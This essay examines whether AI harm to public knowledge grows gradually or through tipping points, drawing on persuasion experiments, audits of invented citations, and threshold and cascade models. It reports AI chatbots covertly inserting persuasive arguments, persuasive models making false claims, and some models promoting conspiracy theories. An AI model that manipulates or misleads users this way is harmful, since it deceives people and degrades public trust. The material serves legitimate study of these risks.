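# Gradual and Sudden Dynamics in AI-Driven Harm to Public Knowledge and Trust

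## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemic harm is damage to a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, settle facts and know whom to trust. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause such harm. Large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, can be used to argue with millions of people at once and to write false or worthless material at almost no cost. How the harm would grow is a separate question. It might rise in step with people's exposure to AI, or it might stay small for years and then jump, and might not fall again when exposure does.

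Epistemic harm is done to a society more than to a person. It begins when newspapers, courts, scientific journals and ordinary conversation get worse at catching mistakes, such as someone's belief in a false rumour about a vaccine. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts, describes several forms of it. Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of the collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The liar's dividend is the benefit a dishonest person gains from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content that imitates broad public agreement where none exists. The panel defines erosion as gradual, whereas the term "epistemic harm" doesn't specify a pace.

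### Persuasion and pollution

AI can harm public knowledge and trust through persuasion, which means changing people's minds directly. It can also cause harm through information pollution, which is growth in false, low-quality or unverifiable content that makes good information harder to find or believe.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat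 did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver and how quickly.

None of that is epistemic harm in itself, because a person who changes her mind after hearing good arguments is better off. But persuasion does not seem to need good arguments. The United Nations panel cites research in which raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from models optimized for persuasion likely to be misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones.

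Invented references in scientific papers are a clear-cut example of pollution, since a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references had always failed to match any database, because of garbled titles or obscure sources, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August held until December. Most sat one or two at a time in otherwise normal papers. Peer review removed few of them. When the team followed biology preprints (papers posted before review) into journals, 85% of the invented references were still there.

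The amount of AI-written text that could pollute public knowledge is growing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. This is a loose measure of exposure, since many AI-written pages are accurate and AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest links. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, compared with 11.6% on the most connected.

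### Four shapes

A dose-response curve, a concept from pharmacology, shows how an effect changes as exposure increases. The exposure might be the share of false items in what people read, or the hours they spend talking politics with a chatbot.

In proportional growth, each extra unit of exposure adds the same amount of harm: H = kE, where H is harm, E is exposure and k is a constant. Twice as many invented references would waste twice as much of readers' time.

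Harm can also rise quickly at first and then level off, as in H = M(1 − e^(−E/c)), where E is exposure, M is the most harm possible, and c sets how soon the curve flattens. Persuasion may work like this, because it is hard to further persuade someone who already agrees. Early exposure then causes most of the harm, and halving exposure after the curve has flattened reduces harm only slightly.

An S-curve stays low at first, rises steeply and then flattens. The steep stretch can look like a collapse to anyone living through it. Still, each level of exposure corresponds to one level of harm, so if exposure returns to where it was, the harm does too.

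A fold does not have that property, and a canoe shows why. A passenger leans slowly out over the side. At each small lean the boat settles at a slight tilt, and if a wave rocks it, it rolls back to that tilt. The tilt is a steady state, a level at which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. The boat rolls back because of feedback: a change sets off effects that act on the change itself. In this case the water pushes up harder on the lower side and opposes the tilt. Beyond a certain lean the push is no longer enough, and every degree of tilt brings on the next. That lean is a tipping point, a level of pressure past which a system moves to a different steady state by its own feedback. It is also a fold, the kind of tipping point at which the good steady state disappears, so that a small further push causes a large drop. The passenger may then stop leaning, but the canoe stays upside down,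 because upside down is a steady state too. This is hysteresis: undoing the cause does not undo the effect, and righting the boat takes a far harder shove than the one that capsized it. (Near the fold the boat also recovers more slowly from each wave, which researchers call critical slowing down.)

Feedback distinguishes a fold from an S-curve, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people stop checking what they read once too much of it is false. The average person's limit is 30% false items, and nine people in ten have a limit between 15% and 45%. The percentage who have stopped checking then follows an S-curve, S = 100/(1 + e^(−(p − 30)/5)), where p is the percentage of items that are false. Now suppose that people who no longer check also pass false items on, so that p = s + 0.4S, where s is the percentage that outside sources supply. If everyone stopped checking, the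 public would add 40 percentage points to p.

| False items from outside (s) | Given up, no feedback | Given up, feedback, supply rising | Given up, feedback, supply falling from a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 90% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 98% |
| 15% | 4.7% | 9.9% | 99% |
| 16% | 5.7% | 99% | 99% |

With feedback, the good steady state disappears at a supply of about 15.3%, and one more percentage point of false material raises the share who have given up from a tenth of the public to nearly all of it. Cutting the supply back to 10% hardly helps, because the public recovers only when the supply drops below about 4.7%. These effects require strong feedback. If a public that never checked added fewer than 20 percentage points, the S-curve would only become steeper.

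Writers on AI often use "threshold" for both cases. The "critical threshold" in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), a mathematical model of growing dependence on AI, is the point where the gradient of a steady-state curve changes most. An ordinary S-curve also has such a point, so finding one does not establish a fold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use even less precise language. In one sentence they describe the risk of epistemic erosion as growing "proportionally" with AI capabilities and verification as becoming "exponentially harder", but they measure neither. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, comes closer to identifying the feedback a fold would need. In his account, claims accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, verifiers tire, and AI systems learn from their own unverified output. He proposes thresholds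 for diagnosing a collapse but has not yet tested them on data.

### Sudden causes, sudden effects, sudden discoveries

Even with the curve settled, the word "sudden" can mislead, because it may describe the cause of a harm, the harm itself or the moment when people notice it. With invented references, these came at different times. The cause was abrupt, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the harm built up over years. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of unmatched references rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024, some 18 months after the release, perhaps because chatbots could by then search the web and compile references. The team posted its audit in May 2026, and a reader who first saw the figure of 147,000 that month might well have concluded that the damage to science had only just happened.

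Harm that is strictly proportional to exposure speeds up whenever exposure does, so a sharp rise over time does not by itself show a tipping point. A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, whose figures appear in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. That is a tenfold rise in about three years, but exposure was accelerating too. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Finding a tipping point requires plotting harm against exposure, and few data sets on public knowledge measure both.

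A slow cause can also have a sudden effect, as when a canoe passenger leans steadily further over until the canoe capsizes. Scandals are hard to classify. An exposé of fake news sites reveals old damage, but it may also do immediate new damage if readers respond by trusting real news sites less.

### Slow erosion and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest account of how slow and sudden change fit together, though her subject is existential risk. This is the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Most writing on that risk assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI system causes one abrupt catastrophe. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, none of them existential, spread through connected systems such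 as markets, governments and networks of trust. They amplify one another and weaken society's ability to correct itself. Once society's fragility passes a critical threshold, a modest shock can set off a collapse.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has become routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Distrust caused by years of fabricated media hinders efforts to restore order, and governments cannot coordinate a response. A society with its trust intact would presumably have suffered badly from the same blackout but then repaired the grid.

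So "gradual" and "sudden" can describe two stages of one process. In terms of the canoe, the years of erosion are the lean and the cyberattack is a wave. The boat can capsize before the lean reaches the fold, because a leaning canoe can be tipped by a wave that would only have rocked an upright one. Grey and Segerie reach a similar view from the decisive side. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They write that such failures have an identifiable trigger, but that the vulnerability builds up beforehand.

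Kasirzadeh responds to two objections. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to the spread of COVID-19. This objection does little to weaken the case for epistemic harm, which can be serious without threatening extinction. The second is that nobody can track so many small interacting disruptions. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This only partly answers the objection, because the need for a warning system does not show that one is possible, and she lists identifying early warning signals among the open questions. The 2040 story shows that the process is coherent, but it gives no estimate of how likely the process is or where the threshold lies.

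In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human influence that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose influence over each system, and losses in one make losses in the others worse. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The loss could become effectively irreversible without a sudden collapse. This is compatible with a fold, because passing a tipping point determines where a society is heading but not how long it takes to get there.

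### Whether small harms are reassuring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI-generated content can measurably change beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence of it manipulating people at scale, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. How much this should reassure a government depends on how harm changes with exposure. If harm is proportional to exposure, today's small figure can be used to forecast future harm. If harm levels off, that forecast will be too high. On an S-curve, the small figure is a poor guide to what comes next, but a government that waits too long can still reverse the harm by cutting exposure. With a fold, it may not be able to, and the small figure gives almost no warning. In the arithmetic above, when 10% of the items supplied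 are false, 1.8% of people have given up checking in the society without feedback and 2.1% in the society heading for a fold, a difference too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The dilemma is mild when harm is reversible, because the only loss from late evidence is the damage done in the meantime. It is severe near a fold, where the harm may be hard to reverse by the time the evidence arrives.

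Epistemic security is the resilience of a society's systems for producing and sharing knowledge. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argues that the level a society needs to handle its crises is rising. If she is right, a public that measures no worse at settling facts than it did a decade ago could still fall short in the next pandemic.

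The possibility of a fold cannot justify every alarm, though, since any small harm is consistent with one. Evidence of feedback strong enough to matter would make the worry specific. Such evidence might show that people who stop checking add to the falsehoods others see, and by how much.

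## How much AI persuasion moves people as exposure grows

Researchers have measured persuasion better than pollution because they can randomly assign people to a persuasive or neutral chatbot and compare their opinions afterwards. These experiments trace most of a dose-response curve for one person. A bigger dose can mean a stronger model, more arguments in one conversation, or more conversations spread over weeks. As models get stronger and conversations get denser, opinions shift quickly at first and then by less and less. Hardly any studies have measured the effect of repeated conversations. None of these experiments has found a threshold past which a slightly larger dose suddenly moves people much further.

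### Stronger models

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one written message of 150 to 250 words. About 26,000 American adults read either a message on a policy issue or nothing, and then gave their opinion. Human researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models wrote the rest. The team measured model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smallest model had 70 million, and the team assumed that the largest had 300 billion.

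A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the strongest commercial models of the day. The curve that fit the data best levels off, and if it holds, a model 100 times larger than the largest one would gain only another 1.25 points. This may be because smaller models were more likely to write incoherent or off-topic messages, and once a model reliably writes clear prose that argues the assigned side of the issue, extra size helps little.

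Many of the same researchers then studied conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published later that year, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. These returns also diminish, since going from ten units of computing power to a hundred adds no more persuasion than going from one to ten.

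Training aimed at a model's behaviour affected persuasion more than the model's size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about equal in size but trained differently in the later stages, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would move a person furthest, and used it to choose each reply. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many commentators fear most, added only 0.4 points.

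Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average setup. In a later contest between AI and expert human persuaders, they used newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and measured effects of about 13 to 14 points. The study designs differ, but a year of rapid progress in AI doesn't seem to have pushed persuasion beyond the range of the earlier estimates.

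Models of similar general ability can differ a good deal in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought 18.7% of people over to the side it argued, after subtracting the change in a comparison group, and xAI's Grok 4 brought over 11.8%. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 points, while a campaign video of under a minute raised it by 13.5. These figures look large beside the others in this section because the researchers counted how many people ended up in favour, not how far people moved along a scale.

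### More arguments in one conversation

In the *Science* experiments, a conversation moved people about three points further than a 200-word message from the same model, a 41% to 52% larger effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, but a smaller experiment could easily miss a three-point gap.

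The number of factual claims seems to matter more than the number of exchanges. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human typing speed, the number of exchanges stayed the same, but the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell from roughly 14 points to roughly 10. This suggests that the first dozen claims added about 0.8 points each and the next 25 about 0.17 each. The estimate is crude because the slowed AI also wrote shorter messages. But across all the human and AI persuaders, the effect rose closely with the logarithm of the number of claims, so this curve also flattens.

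Claims can't fully explain how persuasive chatbots are, though. Chen and colleagues instructed some chatbots to persuade with facts and evidence, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their data, conversations full of sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but conversations that urged a concrete action were more persuasive.

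Persuasion also weakens over long conversations. In the debates recorded in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance less often as the exchange went on, and after about twenty turns they mostly kept it.

The number of false claims people hear can keep growing after persuasion has leveled off. In the average conversation in the *Science* experiments, the AI made 5.6 checkable claims, and 16% of them were inaccurate. In the most persuasive setups, it made 22.1, and 30% were inaccurate. Listeners therefore heard about seven times as many false claims, while their opinions shifted 1.7 times as much. Listeners don't filter out the false claims, either. In the contest with expert persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up bore almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

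### Actions, and what is left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional canvassers. They hired 19 from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points further. Because people can state an opinion in a survey without acting on it, a separate test measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and people who had talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more.

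In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuasion raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A curve based on changes in opinion may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

Most of the effect wears off. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained a month later. In the contest with experts, AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to tell from zero. In the charity test, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

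Fading limits how far repeated conversations can shift someone's opinion. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total after each conversation is then 10, 14, 15.6 and so on, approaching 10/(1 − 0.4), or 16.7 points, and it fades when the conversations stop. This calculation generously assumes that the fifth conversation works as well as the first, but it may still be too low. A loss of 60% every month would leave almost nothing after ten months, whereas AI's effect in the follow-up was still 14% of its original size. If a small part of each conversation's effect is permanent, opinion would climb slowly with every conversation until the person fully agreed. *Talk2AI* (2026), which covers 770 Italian adults over four rounds of conversations with AI, is one of the few data sets that could help show whether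 the shift levels off or keeps growing.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to spend four weeks getting used to it before the main test. They then randomly assigned 1,422 of 3,160 users to a version with hidden instructions and the rest to an ordinary one for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026. At the end, 632 of the ordinary users had one openly persuasive conversation.

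The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Politicians seldom discuss it, so opinions on it should be easy to change, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

"Covert" meant that the chatbot concealed its aim. When a conversation already touched on matters such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, its instructions were to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two against the user's position on it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was to leave the subject alone. A second model screened out insertions at the end of a reply that seemed forced. Participants could see the arguments, and they had agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive content.

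After eight weeks the covert group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The margin of error extends to zero. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

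A separate test before the launch showed that the models could persuade: one direct conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. But the eight weeks contained little persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had come across the topic, so the researchers gave all participants a daily economics story and some suggested topics, and by the end 60% had come across it. Conversations in which the chatbot actually argued its assigned side averaged 1.2 per person, and more than half the group had none. The sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

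So eight weeks of covert persuasion amounted to roughly one brief argument per person. A government can learn a good deal from this about how hard it is to deliver persuasion through ordinary chat, but much less about how hearing such arguments daily affects people. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they received only 1.9 covert arguments on average, compared with 0.8.

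The ten-to-one gap is also between a fresh effect and a faded one, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Adjusting for people the chatbot never argued with raises it to 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The people in this subgroup were not chosen at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. A pilot on another topic during the first four weeks shows the fading more directly. A hidden instruction to speak well of social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations while it was active, by 0.10 three weeks later, and by 0.03 about nine weeks after the researchers removed it. The last effect was not statistically detectable.

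The study could also have missed a slow build-up. Each weekly estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.04 either way, so an effect that grew by 0.005 a week for eight weeks would have produced similar results. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so they did not measure how long either effect lasts. They also tested only one low-profile issue, using only written instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. The researchers expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, and they point out that pushing harder is risky for a company, since even this mild version led users to rate the service as more biased and made them less inclined to keep using it.

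Experiments of this kind compare covert users with ordinary users in the same society, so they also cannot detect influence that spreads from one group to the other. If the covert users changed the opinions of people around them, the ordinary users' opinions might have shifted too, which would have shrunk the measured difference.

### False beliefs and the way back

A fold makes damage hard to undo. Testing whether this happens to one person's beliefs requires misleading people and then trying to correct them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed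 raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had about the same effects. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of participants when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and had it rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. This result shows no sign of hysteresis, but the conditions were favorable to recovery because the correction came at once, addressed every false claim and reached every participant. Outside a laboratory, a correction may come late or never, and people may not trust whoever delivers it.

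The harm per conversation also depends heavily on decisions that AI companies make, and it is easy to change. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to raise belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. In some conversations it ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining effect came partly from true facts arranged to mislead, which fact-checkers will find hard to catch. In a later experiment with no such instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14 points, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23.

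One result suggests possible feedback. People trusted AI more after it had misled them, by about a third of a standard deviation, and each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 5.4 points more persuasion. Even if both relationships are causal, a misleading conversation would make the next one less than two points more effective, an effect far too weak to produce a fold. Distrust has the opposite effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party cut its corrective effect by 28%, so distrust makes people less receptive to AI's good arguments as well as its bad ones.

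### From one person to an electorate

If people make up their minds separately, the change in public opinion is the share of people the persuasion reaches multiplied by its average effect on them, so doubling the reach doubles the change. But a vote has a yes-or-no result, so a gradual shift in opinion can change the outcome abruptly.

Suppose a referendum is on course to fail by 503,000 votes to 497,000, and a chatbot company quietly adds arguments for a Yes vote to its chatbot's answers. Suppose also that the effect matches the 1 point that Velez and colleagues estimated, so that one in every hundred opponents who use the chatbot changes sides.

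| Opponents who use the chatbot | Opponents who switch | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 497,000 (49.70%) | Fails |
| 30% | 1,509 | 498,509 (49.85%) | Fails |
| 50% | 2,515 | 499,515 (49.95%) | Fails |
| 60% | 3,018 | 500,018 (50.00%) | Passes |
| 90% | 4,527 | 501,527 (50.15%) | Passes |

Opinion changes by the same small amount with each extra tenth of opponents exposed, but the law changes all at once because of the rule for counting votes. This isn't a fold, since no feedback is involved, but the result is just as hard to undo. The vote would stand even if a company withdrew its instructions the next morning. Quorums and petitions that force a debate once they have enough signatures work the same way.

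Timing and reach matter as much as persuasive strength. If an open conversation shifted 21 of every 100 opponents, it would need to reach about 14,300 of them, under 3%, on the eve of the vote to shift about 3,000. If it took place a month earlier and 40% of the effect lasted, it would need to reach about 35,700.

The 1-point estimate in this example is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. Rival campaigns may have chatbots too. Even if every opponent used the chatbot, covert persuasion of this strength would switch about half a percent of all voters, enough to change the result only if the margin is about one point or less.

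Over many votes, the jumps in individual results average out. If 100 referendums would each fail, by margins spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, persuasion that narrows every margin by 1 point flips about five of them, and a 2-point narrowing flips about ten. Nobody can predict which ones will flip, but the expected number is proportional to the amount of persuasion.

All of this assumes that persuaded people don't persuade others. Costello and colleagues tested part of that assumption by asking 1,272 participants to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say whether they would share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, a change that could be chance, even though private belief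 rose by more than 20 points. People seem reluctant to repeat in public a falsehood that a chatbot has talked them into, though anyone running a network of artificial accounts can post it without persuading anyone.

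## How beliefs and behaviour spread from person to person

When people influence one another, the change in public opinion no longer equals the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each. If someone comes to believe a rumour, or stops checking what she reads, her friends see this and some of them may do the same. This feedback can produce a fold. Sociologists have modelled it since the 1970s and shown how a small push can move a whole population. There is less evidence that real beliefs behave this way, partly because data can appear to show a tipping point when the people they describe have none.

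### A crowd of one hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot. Joining a riot gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person, so cautious people wait for a bigger crowd than reckless people do.

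Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person riots alone, because nobody else will join a single rioter. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably blame the first riot on a radical crowd and the second on a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

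Granovetter applied the same reasoning to rumours, since people differ in how many others they must hear a story from before they believe it enough to repeat it. His general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The share who have joined stops changing when F(r) = r.

The 0-to-99 crowd is artificial, so he also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 10, about one person in 100 riots. With 12, about four do. Just past 12.2, the number jumps from about six to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25. Below that point the crowd has two steady states, one with a few rioters and one with nearly everyone rioting, and a crowd that starts out calm settles in the first. At 12.2 the first state disappears,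 which makes this a fold. Narrowing the spread again would not end the riot, because the steady state with nearly everyone rioting still exists.

Chance can have the same effect as a change in the crowd. Suppose a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% would contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while some of the others would produce large riots, even though all were drawn from the same population. By the same reasoning, a sudden wave of belief in a rumour is weak evidence that the public has become more gullible.

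These cascades are also fragile. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd that had produced 100 rioters most often produced one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so more predictable. A person with a threshold of 2 who occasionally joins after seeing one rioter can bridge the gap that stopped the second riot. Real people are surely at least that inconsistent, so the extreme sensitivity of the 0-to-99 crowd is probably rare outside the model. The jump in the bell-curve crowd does not depend on a single person in the same way.

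### Sparse and dense networks

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else, but most people see only a few others. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) links 10,000 simulated people at random. Each person watches only her neighbours, the people linked to her. She adopts a new behaviour once a certain fraction of them have, and never gives it up. Watts started with one adopter and recorded whether the behaviour spread through a large part of the network, which he called a global cascade.

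Because the threshold is a fraction of a person's neighbours, people with few neighbours need fewer adopters around them to change. If the threshold is 18%, one adopter is enough for anyone with five neighbours or fewer, since one in five is 20% and one in six is just under 17%. Watts calls these people vulnerable. A single starting person can set off a global cascade only if the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. Once the behaviour has spread through that cluster, people with more neighbours see several adopters around them and adopt it too.

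The cluster appears and disappears where Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ = z. Here pₖ is the share of people with k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. As k rises, k(k − 1) grows but ρₖ shrinks, so the equation can have two solutions, with global cascades possible between them. At a threshold of 18%, cascades are possible when people have between about one and six neighbours on average. The network is in disconnected pieces below that range, and too few people are vulnerable above it. At this threshold, people with five neighbours or fewer are vulnerable, and their share is 92% when the average is three, 45% when it is six and 7% when it is ten.

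Near the sparse end of this range, cascades come in all sizes, with many small ones and a few large ones, so the medium-sized ones give some idea of how large a cascade can get. Near the dense end, almost every new behaviour dies out at once, because most people have too many neighbours for one adopter to influence them. But the vulnerable cluster still exists, and a cascade that reaches it spreads to nearly everyone. Watts saw one such cascade in 1,000 trials near this edge, and nothing about its starting point distinguished it from those that died out. A society in this condition could resist hundreds of false rumours and then believe one that was no more convincing, so its past resistance would be weak evidence that it is safe.

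Watts also found that global cascades are more likely in networks where people's thresholds vary more, which fits Granovetter's bell-curve result. They are less likely in networks where a few people have very many neighbours and most have few. People in his model never change back, however, so it cannot show whether a cascade of false belief would reverse.

### One source or several

A single neighbour is enough to influence the people who start Watts's cascades, just as a single contact is enough to pass on a cold or a football score. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call this simple contagion and distinguish it from complex contagion, which requires reinforcement from two or more people.

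Complex contagion requires more than one source, and 20 conversations with the same enthusiast count as one. A disease, by contrast, can spread through repeated contact with one person. If a sick colleague has a 5% chance of infecting someone at each meeting, the chance of infection after 20 meetings is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need to encounter a belief or behaviour from several others before adopting it. Some actions, such as strikes, are worthwhile only if others take part. Some claims become credible only when different people confirm them. Some behaviour seems legitimate only when friends have already adopted it. Emotions can also build up when people gather. Of these reasons, credibility matters most directly for public knowledge. A bizarre story from one acquaintance might be his invention, but the same story from three people who seem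 unconnected is harder to dismiss. The need for several sources therefore works as a rough check on falsehood, provided that the sources are independent.

The need for more than one source also changes which friendships matter. A long tie links people who have few friends in common, such as a villager and a cousin in the city. News of a job can cross it easily, but an idea that needs two sources cannot cross a single tie. Centola and Macy therefore argued that complex contagions need wide bridges, made up of several ties between two groups. Physical neighbourhoods have many such bridges. *Complex contagions* (2022) describes how large networks of peers on sites such as Facebook can form them across long distances.

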